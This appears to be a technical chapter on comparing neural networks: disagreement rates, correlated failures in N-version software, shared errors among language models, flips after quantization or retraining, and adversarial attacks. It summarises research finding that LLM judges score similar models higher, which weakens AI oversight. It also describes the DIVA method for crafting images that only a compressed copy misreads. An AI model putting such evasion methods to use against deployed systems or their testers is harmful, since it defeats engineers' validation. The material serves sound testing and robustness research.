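The search started from random noise instead of a seed image, with no limit on how much it could change. For the digits, 30 people each rated 720 of these images, 20 for each pair of networks, and 100 ordinary test images. They used a five-point scale from 0 to 100% to rate how likely each digit was to be present. For CIFAR-10, the experiment was run twice with 30 people each time, using 420 new images and 60 ordinary ones. Golan and colleagues scored each network by the correlation between its probabilities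 and each person's ratings.

When both networks had been trained only to assign labels, the images usually looked meaningless to people, so both networks were wrong. One digit classifier's training had included images without digits, yet it still labelled the noise as digits. But when Golan and colleagues paired an ordinary digit classifier with a network that also models what images of each class look like, the image nearly always showed a recognisable digit, and the digit matched the modelling network's label.

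Overall, the best digit classifier was Analysis by Synthesis, which has a separate variational autoencoder for each digit and picks the digit whose autoencoder best fits the image. It also beat the other digit classifiers when the search started from real digits instead of noise. The best CIFAR-10 classifier combined ordinary training with a model of the images. None of the networks predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of the other people's ratings did.

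But the ranking depended on the images. On the ordinary digits alone, Analysis by Synthesis matched people less well than the networks that had learned only to assign labels. A tester who chooses the network that best matches people on synthetic disagreements could therefore choose the worse one for everyday use. Human judgement also fails when the image is ambiguous, as some of these were, and when people are bad at the task, such as detecting malicious programs.

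Testers can avoid meaningless images by looking for disagreements among existing photographs. Cheung, Grant and colleagues (2024), in *Let's disagree to agree*, did this with 1,355 vision models. For each photograph, they computed the share of pairs of models that agree:

$$p_{\text{agree}} = \frac{\sum_j T_j^2 - n}{n(n-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of models and *T*ⱼ is the number that chose label *j*. If seven of ten models choose "dog" and three choose "wolf", the score is (49 + 9 − 10) / 90, or about 0.53. The calculation doesn't require correct labels, so people have to examine only the photographs with the lowest scores. Some photographs divided the models at every level of accuracy. But Cheung and colleagues note that higher accuracy forces more agreement, because models that label a photograph correctly all give it the same label.

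### How much error agreement can hide

We can work out exactly how the disagreement rate depends on errors when every input has one correct label. Let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be the two networks' error rates, *b* the share of inputs on which both are wrong, and *s* the share on which both give the same wrong label. Only the first network is wrong on *e*₁ − *b* of the inputs, only the second on *e*₂ − *b*, and both are wrong with different labels on *b* − *s*. Adding these gives the disagreement rate:

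$$D = e_1 + e_2 - b - s$$

The disagreement rate can therefore never exceed the sum of the two error rates, but it can be much smaller. Two networks that are each wrong on 5% of inputs can disagree on anything from 0 to 10%:

| How the errors overlap | Both wrong (*b*) | Same wrong label (*s*) | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never on the same input | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Independent, with only two classes | 0.25% | 0.25% | 9.5% |
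| Always on the same inputs, with different labels | 5% | 0 | 5% |
| Always on the same inputs, with the same label | 5% | 5% | 0 |

If two networks disagree on 4% of inputs, their error rates add up to at least 4%, so at least one network is wrong on 2% of inputs or more. The disagreement rate puts no upper limit on either error rate.

A tester can conclude from agreement that two networks are right only by assuming that *s* is small. Engineers made the same assumption when they proposed writing two versions of safety-critical programs and accepting every test result on which the versions agreed.

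### Do separately written programs fail independently?

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program read simulated radar data and produced 241 yes-or-no results per input, including the final decision on whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

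Every program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used different tests for each program, because a single set might have removed the faults the programs shared. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from those of a 28th, "gold" program, which had already undergone several million tests.

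The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 0.97% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have led to about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence with a test statistic of 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed for 99% confidence.

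Programmers working far apart still wrote programs that failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and an Irvine program failed on all of those inputs. The Irvine program failed only 936 times in a million, so if the two had failed independently, they would probably have failed together at most once.

Knight and Leveson traced some of the failures to common misunderstandings. One part of the task was to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. More than one programmer checked for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed whenever the second did. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Yet this fault made programs fail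 together on only eight inputs, so programs with the same mistake don't always fail on the same inputs.

Voting still helped. A later paper, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single programs and 0.00004 for groups of three that vote. That is about a 17-fold improvement, but the rate would have been roughly 0.000001 if the programs had failed independently.

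Knight and Leveson wrote the reply because Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students had attacked the experiment. One objection was that a UCLA experiment had produced different results. The UCLA team removed 82 faults from its six programs before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical. Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA researchers had counted faults in the code and hadn't tested whether the programs failed on the same inputs. This is a good answer, because Knight and Leveson's own data show that identical faults and failures on the same inputs are only loosely connected.

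The critics also blamed casual programming by students and too little testing. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs were more reliable than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. They also said the newer 64-page UCLA specification prescribed algorithms in such detail that the programs could not differ much. Neither side had compared programming methods in a controlled experiment, so the claim that better methods would remove common failures remained untested.

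Another objection matters more for comparing outputs. One of the former students argued that a vote goes wrong only if programs make similar errors at the same time, whereas Knight and Leveson had counted every joint failure. If two programs fail in different ways, comparing them reveals a problem, so some of the 1,255 joint failures might have been detectable. Knight and Leveson reported that voting separately on each of the 241 results gave the same outcome as before. Each result is yes or no, so two programs that get it wrong must give the same answer. This is good evidence that shared errors caused most of the failed votes.

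According to Knight and Leveson, a NASA-led group that included one of the critics ran a second experiment, testing 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs, and also found that the programs didn't fail independently. The group's paper, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, points out that although hardware parts can wear out independently, design mistakes aren't necessarily independent.

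Even a favourable experiment couldn't have justified the assumption of independence for the most critical systems. Airliner regulations require critical systems to fail no more than about once in a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can show independence at that level, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to replace an experiment.

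### Shared errors among language models

The Shape of Code reports that people are again experimenting with multiple versions of the same program, because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. Using several models instead of several programmers helps only to the extent that the models make different errors.

Kim and colleagues measured this with multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one covering 71 models and the other 349. For each pair of models, they computed how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong (*s*/*b* in the notation above). This rate averaged 60% on the smaller leaderboard, where random choices among the wrong answers would have given 33%. On the larger one it averaged 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choices.

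Suppose two models are each wrong on 30% of questions and both wrong on 20%. If each picked at random from three wrong options whenever it erred, they would share the same wrong answer on 6.7% of questions and disagree on 33.3%. If they instead match on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, they share the same wrong answer on 12% and disagree on 28%. Comparing the models then misses nearly twice as many shared errors, even though their accuracy is the same.

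One pair of models, from Google and Writer, had no publicly stated connection. Both were wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. A tester who compared their answers would have found almost none of these errors.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when the researchers controlled for company and design. The questions may explain part of this. Writers of multiple-choice tests try to make some wrong answers tempting, so models that answer wrongly can be expected to agree more often than if they chose at random. If the official answer is wrong, two models that both answer correctly count as sharing an error, and this happens more often with accurate models.

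Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that uses the models' probabilities. It extends an older measure, error consistency, which counts how often two models are both right or both wrong. Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as a match, so two models that are always wrong in different ways get a perfect score. Goel and colleagues instead calculate how often the models would give the same answer if each drew its answers according to its probabilities:

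$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

The sums run over the *n* questions *x* and the options *o* for each. *c*exp is the agreement expected from two independent models of the same quality. With four options and two models that assign an average probability of 0.9 to the right answer, it is 0.9² + 0.1²/3, or about 0.813. If the observed agreement is 0.86, κ is 0.25. κ is 0 for independent models and 1 for identical, fully confident ones.

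Goel and colleagues found that errors became more similar as models became more capable. They also had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. After adjusting for the judged models' accuracy, the correlation between score and similarity was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, one Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although on the multiple-choice version the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

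Both studies appeared in the first half of 2025, so they don't show whether the trend has continued in newer models. Their results are still a reason not to choose a reference for accuracy alone, because an accurate reference may share more of the tested model's errors.

### Using disagreement as a warning

Some systems handle a disagreement without identifying which version is wrong. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, in which two separately written programs control the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differ by more than a threshold for long enough, the system disconnects and the crew uses backup procedures. On a Swedish railway, signals turn red when two programs disagree. Both designs need a safe fallback, and disagreements must be rare enough that the fallback doesn't constantly interrupt service.

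As a fallback, a language model can give no answer or pass the question to a larger model. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, tested whether comparing two quantized copies of one small model can show when to use the fallback. An 8-bit copy of Qwen3-0.6B (0.6 billion weights) answered 8,398 multiple-choice questions, and a rougher copy processed the same questions. The best of the nine rougher copies they tried used 6 bits.

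Each warning signal's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The best disagreement signal tested, based on how little probability the 6-bit copy gave to the 8-bit copy's answer, scored 0.684. The 8-bit copy's own uncertainty, measured by how evenly it spread its probabilities over the options, scored 0.682 without a second copy, and the difference is well within chance.

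Abstaining whenever the two copies give different answers works poorly. They differed on 15.8% of the questions, which, based on Khan and T's figures, included about 21% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. Abstaining would raise accuracy from 49.5% on all questions to only about 53% on the remaining ones, and roughly a third of the withheld answers would have been correct. On about 40% of all questions, the copies agreed on the same wrong answer.

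Using the second copy also means reading about 76% more weight data per question than the 8-bit copy needs alone. When Khan and T had the model abstain on the most doubtful 20% of questions, accuracy on the rest was 53.8% with the disagreement signal and 53.7% with the signal that needs no extra computation. Asking the 8-bit copy again with the options in a different order worked better, at 55.9%, but took a full extra run.

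The signal doesn't seem to depend on quantization itself. Khan and T added random noise to the weights, with the same average error as 4-bit rounding, and got a signal about as good. The signal also got worse as the copies became rougher. By one measure, a 3-bit copy disagreed more with the 8-bit copy's right answers than with its wrong ones, because the 3-bit copy's answers were close to random and differed most from the 8-bit copy's where the 8-bit copy was confident.

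Khan and T tested only two small models, with simulated quantization, so larger models may behave differently. A 1.7-billion-weight version of Qwen3 gave similar results, with 0.766 for disagreement and 0.767 for the free signal. When they used this larger model as the fallback, passing it the 20% of questions with the strongest disagreement signal raised accuracy from 49.5% to 54.7%. Without the second copy, they could pass on 44% of the questions with the same computing budget, chosen using the free signal, and accuracy reached 59.3%.

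## How much do two versions of a network disagree on ordinary inputs?

Hao and colleagues compared three ImageNet classifiers with their 8-bit copies. Exactly one of the two networks was right on 6.3% to 8.1% of ordinary photographs, depending on the design. When the team searched for small alterations that fool the copy but not the original, it succeeded for 92.3% to 97% of the starting photographs. These results are compatible because the search counts photographs with a disagreement somewhere nearby, while the first comparison counts only those on which the networks already differ without any alteration.

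In the toy case, the tested network outputs "go" above 0.50 and the reference does so above 0.55. If ordinary inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the networks disagree on 5% of them. A searcher who can change an input by up to 0.12 can reach a disagreement from any seed between 0.38 and 0.67, which includes about 25% of the seeds on which the networks agree. The success rate rises to 63% with an allowed change of 0.30 and to practically 100% with 0.50, but the disagreement rate stays at 5%. Even if the reference's threshold were 0.501, so that the networks disagreed on only 0.1% of inputs, a searcher allowed a change of 0.50 would almost always succeed.

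Even small changes to an image are usually enough to make two networks disagree, so a success rate near 100% at causing disagreement is a poor guide to how often the networks differ on unaltered inputs.

### Counting disagreements and flips

To measure the disagreement rate *D*, a tester runs both networks on a fixed set of *N* inputs and counts the different labels:

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max f(x_i)\neq\arg\max g(x_i)\right]$$

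The term after the sum sign is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match. For steering networks, the tester counts the inputs on which the two outputs differ by more than the tolerance τ.

If the set is a random sample of the inputs the network will receive in use, the tester can also calculate a margin of error. For a disagreement rate of 8.1% on 30,000 inputs, the margin is about 0.3 percentage points either way. If the networks agree on all of 10,000 inputs, the true rate is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. This calculation doesn't work for inputs found by a search, because they aren't a random sample.

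Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, notes that researchers call disagreement caused by retraining "churn". Churn includes the corrections that an update is supposed to make, so a high value isn't necessarily bad. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, therefore count only the harmful changes. A negative flip is an input that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong, and the negative flip rate is

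$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_i^{\text{old}} = y_i \;\text{ and }\; \hat{y}_i^{\text{new}} \neq y_i\right]$$

where *y*ᵢ is the correct label and the hats mark the two versions' labels. Unlike the disagreement rate, this requires correct labels. A positive flip is the reverse, an old mistake that the new version corrects. The versions can also disagree by giving two different wrong labels, on a share *W* of the inputs. If PFR is the positive flip rate and *A* is accuracy, then

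$$D = \text{NFR} + \text{PFR} + W, \qquad A_{\text{old}} - A_{\text{new}} = \text{NFR} - \text{PFR}$$

Two versions of a network can have the same accuracy and still disagree on a large share of inputs. The accuracy gap is the difference between the share of inputs that only the first version gets right and the share that only the second gets right, whereas the disagreement rate includes the sum of these shares.

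### The 8.1% behind a two-point gap

The ResNet50 classifier tested by Hao and colleagues had an accuracy of 72.1%, and its 8-bit copy had 70.1%. The copy was wrong on 1,510 images that the original had classified correctly, and right on 925 that the original had misclassified. The percentages imply a set of 30,000 images, so

$$\frac{1510 + 925}{30000} \approx 8.1\%, \qquad \frac{1510 - 925}{30000} \approx 2.0\%$$

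Someone who sees only the two accuracies would conclude that the copy makes two more mistakes per hundred photographs. In fact it makes about five new mistakes and corrects about three old ones. The other two designs show the same pattern:

| Design | Original's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Sum of both flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 72.1% | 70.1% | 1,510 | 925 | 8.1% |
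| MobileNet | 69.1% | 67.4% | 1,199 | 677 | 6.3% |
| DenseNet121 | 73.5% | 71.0% | 1,567 | 816 | 7.9% |

Hao and colleagues describe the sum as the share of images on which the models disagree, but it leaves out images to which the two networks give different wrong labels. ResNet50 and its copy were both wrong on about 7,400 images. If they had given different labels to all of those, the disagreement rate would be 33%. The true rate must lie between 8.1% and 33%, and is probably much closer to 8.1%.

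Rounding may not be the only cause of the changes. Hao and colleagues made the copies with quantization-aware training, which simulates the rounding while the network is learning so that the weights can adapt to it. A copy's weights can therefore differ from the original's by more than rounding alone would cause.

### Changed answers in compressed language models

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found the same effect in language models. They compressed several chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families with six quantization schemes and compared the copies with the 16-bit originals on seven sets of questions. Accuracy usually changed by less than a percentage point. They called an answer a "flip" if it changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. With one 8-bit scheme, the smallest Llama 2 model lost 2.4 points of accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice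 test covering 57 subjects, but 13.6% of its answers flipped.

Cohere's Command R+ scored 69.522% on the GSM8K mathematics problems both before and after 8-bit quantization, yet 12.4% of its answers flipped between correct and incorrect. Since accuracy didn't change, about 6.2% of the answers must have gone from correct to incorrect, and the same share the other way.

How many answers flip depends on more than the number of bits. A scheme that rounded only the weights to 8 bits flipped at most 1.4% of the chat models' answers on any of the seven tasks. Another scheme, which also rounded the intermediate values the models compute, flipped up to 5.4%. The two schemes differ in other ways too, so rounding the intermediate values may not explain the whole gap.

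These flips exclude changes from one wrong answer to another, which would add about 40% to the MMLU figures. In their appendix, Dutta and colleagues report flips of 4.6% with 8 bits and 8.1% with 4 bits for the largest Llama 2 chat model, but their tables show that these figures include wrong-to-wrong changes. Without those changes, the figures are 3.3% and 5.7%.

Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly cancel, which seems odd. A random change to a right answer always makes it wrong, while a random change to a wrong answer on a four-option question has only a one-in-three chance of making it right. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the margin, the gap between the probabilities of the model's best and second-best options. A small disturbance can change an answer only if the margin is small, and margins tend to be smaller when the model is wrong. For the largest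 Llama 2 chat model on MMLU, the average margin was 0.76 for right answers and 0.43 for wrong ones.

By their figures, this model gets about 632 of 1,000 MMLU questions right and 368 wrong before quantization. 4-bit quantization changes 5.0% of the right answers, creating 32 new mistakes. It also changes 13.2% of the wrong answers, or 49, and about 24 of these become right because the correct option is often the model's second choice. The quantized copy therefore gets 624 right, so its score drops by less than one percentage point even though 81 answers have changed.

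It is less clear whether the changes matter to users. Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to the 80 open-ended, two-part questions of MT-Bench, and the score of the largest Llama 2 chat model fell from 7.43 to 7.06 out of 10 with one 8-bit scheme. They take this as evidence that flips are associated with worse writing. But the score of the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model rose from 6.52 to 6.86 with another 8-bit scheme, which they attribute to noise in GPT-4's grading. If noise can produce that gain, it could also produce much of the loss, which is similar in size. They also read the answers themselves and found that the compressed models followed instructions less well, which supports their view, but they describe this assessment as subjective.

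The newest figures come from Khan and T, who count every changed answer, including changes between wrong ones. Quantizing the smaller Qwen3 model from 16 to 8 bits changed 5.0% of its answers and moved its accuracy from 49.6% to 49.5%. They then compared rougher copies with the 8-bit one:

| Bits per weight | Accuracy, 0.6 billion weights | Answers changed | Accuracy, 1.7 billion weights | Answers changed |
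|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 49.5% | – | 67.5% | – |
| 6 | 49.8% | 15.8% | 67.6% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 47.3% | 32.4% | 65.1% | 18.5% |
| 4, finer rounding | 39.6% | 44.0% | 60.8% | 27.8% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 74.3% | not tested | not tested |

Both 6-bit copies score slightly higher than the 8-bit ones, so an engineer who looks only at accuracy would think nothing had been lost. The larger model changes fewer answers at every step. The smaller model's 3-bit copy changes almost exactly 75% of its answers, the rate expected from random guessing among four options.

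### How far apart are the probabilities?

Counting labels ignores how far apart the probabilities are. To measure that, researchers use distances between the networks' full lists of probabilities. For one input, let *p* be the original's probabilities and *q* the copy's. Two common measures are total variation (TV) and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v |p(v) - q(v)|, \qquad \text{KL} = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

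The sums run over all possible outputs *v*. TV is the amount of probability that has moved from some outputs to others. KL puts more weight on outputs that have high probability under the original and low probability under the copy.

For a single input, neither TV nor KL determines whether the label flips. If a two-class network's probabilities change from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the label flips, although TV is only 0.02 and KL is 0.0008. If they change from 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.60 and 0.40, the label stays the same, although TV is 0.30 and KL is 0.23. However, a flip provably requires a TV of at least half the original network's margin. With probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, the margin is 0.80, so any copy with a TV below 0.40 must keep the label.

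Almeida Felicio altered 19 open language models in nine ways, such as quantization, removing weights or layers, and adding random noise, to make 802 copies. She ran each copy and its original on the same text and recorded, at each token (a word or part of a word), whether the two would choose a different next token. The share of changed tokens was close to the average total variation distance (TV) between the two models' next-token probabilities. The median ratio of the share to the average TV was 1.05, and for 95% of the copies it was between 0.89 and 1.29. An average TV of 0.05 therefore typically meant that about 5% of tokens changed.

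Compression reports usually give KL divergence, which is harder to convert into a share of flips (cases where the two networks' top tokens differ). When compression slightly shifts a network's raw outputs, the margin between the top two tokens changes in proportion to the shift, and so does the share of flips. KL is zero when the two networks' token probabilities match and can't be negative, so at first it grows with the square of the shift. The share of flips therefore grows roughly with the square root of KL, and halving it requires cutting KL to about a quarter. In one family of models, quantization-aware training reduced KL to 0.29–0.57 of its level under ordinary quantization, but reduced flips only to 0.55–0.77 of theirs.

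The conversion from KL to flips also depends on the text, because reports average KL over tokens. Suppose one copy has a KL of 0.01 on each of four tokens, while another has 0.04 on one token and 0 on the other three. Both average 0.01, but if flips grow with the square root of KL, the first copy should have twice as many. Almeida Felicio compared pairs of copies, across different models and texts, whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. The copy with the lower KL had more flips in 10.8% of the pairs, while the copy with the lower TV had more flips in only 1.3%.

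The ratio near 1 is only an observed regularity. In a later test on new models, with predictions registered in advance, the median fell to 0.91 for one model on computer code. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) repeats the check on a network that picks from a closed set of options instead of writing text. Rounding the weights gave a median ratio of 0.92, but TV was a poor guide when parts of the network were deleted.

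A changed token doesn't always change the answer. If a copy changed 1% of tokens independently, about 63% of 100-token passages would contain at least one change. Changes tend to cluster, so the real share would be lower, and many changes only swap one good wording for another. Copies with similar flip rates can also differ greatly in accuracy. Almeida Felicio removed weights from a Gemma model with two methods that produced the same KL and nearly the same flip rate on GSM8K. One method lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, and the other raised it by 4.8.

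### When a network is retrained

Unlike compression, which starts from a finished network, an update often involves training a new one. Yan and colleagues found that even repeating the same training causes many flips. Two ResNet152 classifiers with different random starting weights both reached 78.3% accuracy on ImageNet but differed on 10.4% of the test images. Because their accuracy was equal, the positive and negative flips must balance, so replacing one network with the other could cause negative flips on up to 5.2% of images without improving accuracy.

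Even replacing AlexNet with ResNet152, a much newer and stronger design, causes negative flips on about 3% of images, although it reduces errors substantially overall. Users may notice the new mistakes more than the corrections. Yan and colleagues give the example of photo collection software, where every new mistake on an old photo feels like a step backward. Other programs may also depend on the network's old answers and break when these change.

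Flips are still much rarer than they would be if the two versions made mistakes independently. In the same study, an old and a new ResNet18 classifier had error rates of 30.24% and 30.29%, respectively. If their errors were independent, the old one would be right and the new one wrong on 0.6976 × 30.29%, or 21.1%, of images. The measured rate was 6.44%, because the two networks mostly fail on the same images.

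### Training the new version to agree

A new version could avoid all negative flips by copying the old one, but then it would also repeat every mistake. Yan and colleagues' method, focal distillation, tries to copy the old network mainly where it was right. It adds a penalty to the usual training cost:

$$\sum_{i}\left[\alpha + \beta\,\mathbf{1}(\hat{y}_i^{\text{old}} = y_i)\right]\cdot\frac{1}{2}\left\|z^{\text{new}}(x_i) - z^{\text{old}}(x_i)\right\|^2$$

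Here *z* is a network's list of logits. The penalty grows as the new network's logits move away from the old one's. With α = 1 and β = 5, a difference counts six times as much on an image the old network got right as on one it got wrong. The method needs correct labels, but it uses only training images, which already have them.

The table gives results for three updates from a ResNet18 with an error rate of 30.24%. The positive flips can be calculated from the other columns, since the accuracy gap is the difference between positive and negative flips.

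| New network | Training | Error rate | Negative flips | Positive flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | ordinary | 30.29% | 6.44% | 6.39% |
| ResNet18 | focal distillation | 30.47% | 2.35% | 2.12% |
| ResNet50 | ordinary | 25.85% | 4.89% | 9.28% |
| ResNet50 | focal distillation | 26.53% | 2.92% | 6.63% |
| DenseNet161 | ordinary | 22.86% | 4.03% | 11.41% |
| DenseNet161 | focal distillation | 23.83% | 2.56% | 8.97% |

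When the new network has the same design as the old one, the method removes almost two-thirds of the negative flips and adds only 0.18 points to the error rate. The error rate rises more when the update is a real improvement. With ResNet50, focal distillation prevents negative flips on 2.0% of images but also loses positive flips on 2.7%, so the error rate rises by 0.68 points. The new network has evidently also learned some of the old one's mistakes.

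Copying only the old network's right answers worked worse. With α = 0 and β = 1, the error rate for the ResNet18 update rose to 31.52%, and negative flips fell only to 5.25%. Yan and colleagues think that a network has to see the old one's behaviour on all images to imitate it well on any of them. Putting too much weight on the right answers (β = 20) raised negative flips to 6.94%, more than with ordinary training.

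Ensembles avoid the loss of accuracy. Yan and colleagues averaged the outputs of 16 separately trained ResNet18 networks for the old version and of 16 others for the new one. Negative flips fell to 1.70%, and the error rate was about 26%, lower than for a single network. This method requires running 16 networks on every image, which Yan and colleagues consider impractical at large scale.

Focal distillation and small ensembles didn't help much when the update added new classes. Yan and colleagues trained an old network on 500 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and a new one on all of them, then compared the two on images from the original 500. Ordinary training caused negative flips on 8.05% of the images. Focal distillation reduced this to 7.07% at best, and small ensembles to 6.72%.

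*FlipGuard* (2024) deals with negative flips that occur when developers train a language model to match people's preferences. It is hard to decide which of the old model's outputs were right and therefore worth preserving, because many different texts can be good answers.

### Updates that open new weaknesses

An update can also make a network vulnerable to alterations that its predecessor withstood. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, call this a robustness negative flip. An image counts as one if an attack finds no adversarial example within the limit ε for the old network but does find one for the new network:

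$$\text{RNF} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}^{\text{old}}(x_i') = y_i \;\text{ and }\; \hat{y}^{\text{new}}(x_i'') \neq y_i\right]$$

The altered images *x'* and *x''* come from separate attacks on the old and the new network, since adversarial examples don't always transfer.

If the old network classifies every alteration within the limit correctly, it is also right about *x''*, which the new network gets wrong. Every true robustness negative flip therefore provides an adversarial difference-inducing input on which only the new network is wrong. The reverse doesn't hold, because the old network may be right about *x''* but wrong about some other alteration of the same image. The two networks then disagree near that seed without a robustness negative flip. The attack can also miss an adversarial example for the old network and so count a false flip. A tester can catch some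 of these false flips by running the old network on *x''*.

Angioni and colleagues took seven CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench, a public benchmark for networks trained to resist adversarial examples. They attacked each one on 2,000 test images with 50 steps of AutoPGD, a refined version of PGD, allowing changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. They ranked the networks by how often each withstood the attack and treated replacing any network with another as a possible update, which gives 21 updates to a more robust network and 21 to a less robust one.

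They found that networks with better overall robustness still failed on altered images that their predecessors had withstood. Like accuracy, an overall robustness score can rise despite these failures because it reflects only the difference between newly gained and newly lost images. An image was very rarely both an ordinary and a robustness negative flip. The new network usually still classified the unaltered image correctly, so a comparison on ordinary test images wouldn't have revealed the new weakness.

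Their remedy, robustness-congruent adversarial training, starts from the more robust network that is meant to replace the old one. It trains this network for 12 more passes through 40,000 images, altering each image to make the following cost as high as possible and then adjusting the weights to reduce it:

$$\gamma\,L(y, f(x')) + \alpha\,d(f, f^{\text{src}}) + \beta\,\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}^{\text{old}}(x') = y\right] d(f, f^{\text{old}})$$

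*L* is the error with respect to the correct label, and *d* is half the squared distance between two networks' logits on the altered image *x'*. The α term keeps the network being trained close to *f*ˢʳᶜ, the robust network it started from, on all images. The β term keeps it close to the old network only where the old one classifies *x'* correctly. The three weights add up to 1. Focal distillation imitates only the old network, not the better *f*ˢʳᶜ, so it can also pass on the old network's weaknesses.

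In their experiments, this reduced both kinds of negative flip more effectively than focal distillation, with or without adversarial training. Angioni and colleagues also prove that training with a limit on negative flips still converges, as the data grow, on the best network within that limit. But that network may be less accurate than the best one without the limit, and the researchers chose their settings to minimize flips rather than errors.

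*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) studies networks that need frequent updates because researchers keep publishing new types of attack. The makers of a network already in use want to defend it against each new attack quickly without losing its protection against earlier ones.

Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, studied Android malware detectors, which developers retrain regularly because attackers keep changing their programs. After an update, detectors missed up to 3% to 6% of the malware they had caught before. This can happen even when the average detection rate improves. Adding the focal distillation penalty cut these losses by up to half and in most cases kept detection competitive. The experiments used collected apps rather than apps altered to fool a particular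 detector, so these are ordinary negative flips. An attacker could exploit one by sending out old malware again.

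## What if the tested network is a compressed copy or runs on other hardware?

Hao and colleagues point out that a company may need thousands of compressed copies of a network to suit all the phones or cameras its customers use, so its engineers typically validate and debug only the original, which is the reference network here. If an attacker makes a copy fail on an image that the original still gets right, engineers who test the original on that image will see a correct answer and may conclude that nothing is wrong.

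Unlike most attackers, this one has a reason to care what the reference network outputs. The advantage disappears if the engineers also run the copy. Hao and colleagues assume they won't, mainly because there are so many versions to check. They cite Facebook's estimate that its networks run on more than 2,000 different chip designs, but they don't cite any survey of how companies investigate suspicious inputs.

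### Altered images that only the copy misreads

Their attack, DIVA, looks for a small alteration that lowers the copy's probability for the correct label while keeping the original's high. They tested it on the same three ImageNet classifiers, 8-bit copies and 3,000 photographs as PGD, with the same limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel value.

The 92.3% to 97% success rate given earlier, for photographs that only the copy misclassified, assumes full access to both networks. PGD, which doesn't use the original network, succeeded roughly a third to a half of the time. In one example, the copy labelled an altered photograph of a pineapple "cairn" (a pile of stones) with 79.2% probability, while the original still labelled it "pineapple" with 76.1% probability. People can't tell the altered photograph from the unaltered one.

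The two networks disagree by a wide margin in these cases. On unaltered photographs, their probabilities for the correct label differed by 7.9 percentage points on average. PGD widened the gap to between 18.6 and 25 points, and DIVA to between 56.6 and 72.4.

DIVA fools the copy almost as often as PGD does, even though it also tries to keep the original network's answer correct. It fooled the ResNet50 copy on 97.0% of the photographs, whether or not the original was fooled too, compared with 98.7% for PGD. DIVA's rate was also 1.7 points lower than PGD's for DenseNet121, and 3.6 points lower for MobileNet.

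However, DIVA is easier to detect than PGD if the engineers run both networks, because every successful DIVA image makes them disagree.

DIVA also worked on pruned copies, with a success rate of at least 97.8%. PGD's success rate was much closer to DIVA's on pruned copies than on quantized ones. Hao and colleagues suggest that pruning changes the weights more than quantization does, so an attack on the copy is less likely to fool the original too. On 17.1% to 33.5% of unaltered images, either the pruned copy or its original was right, but not both, compared with at most 8.1% for quantized copies.

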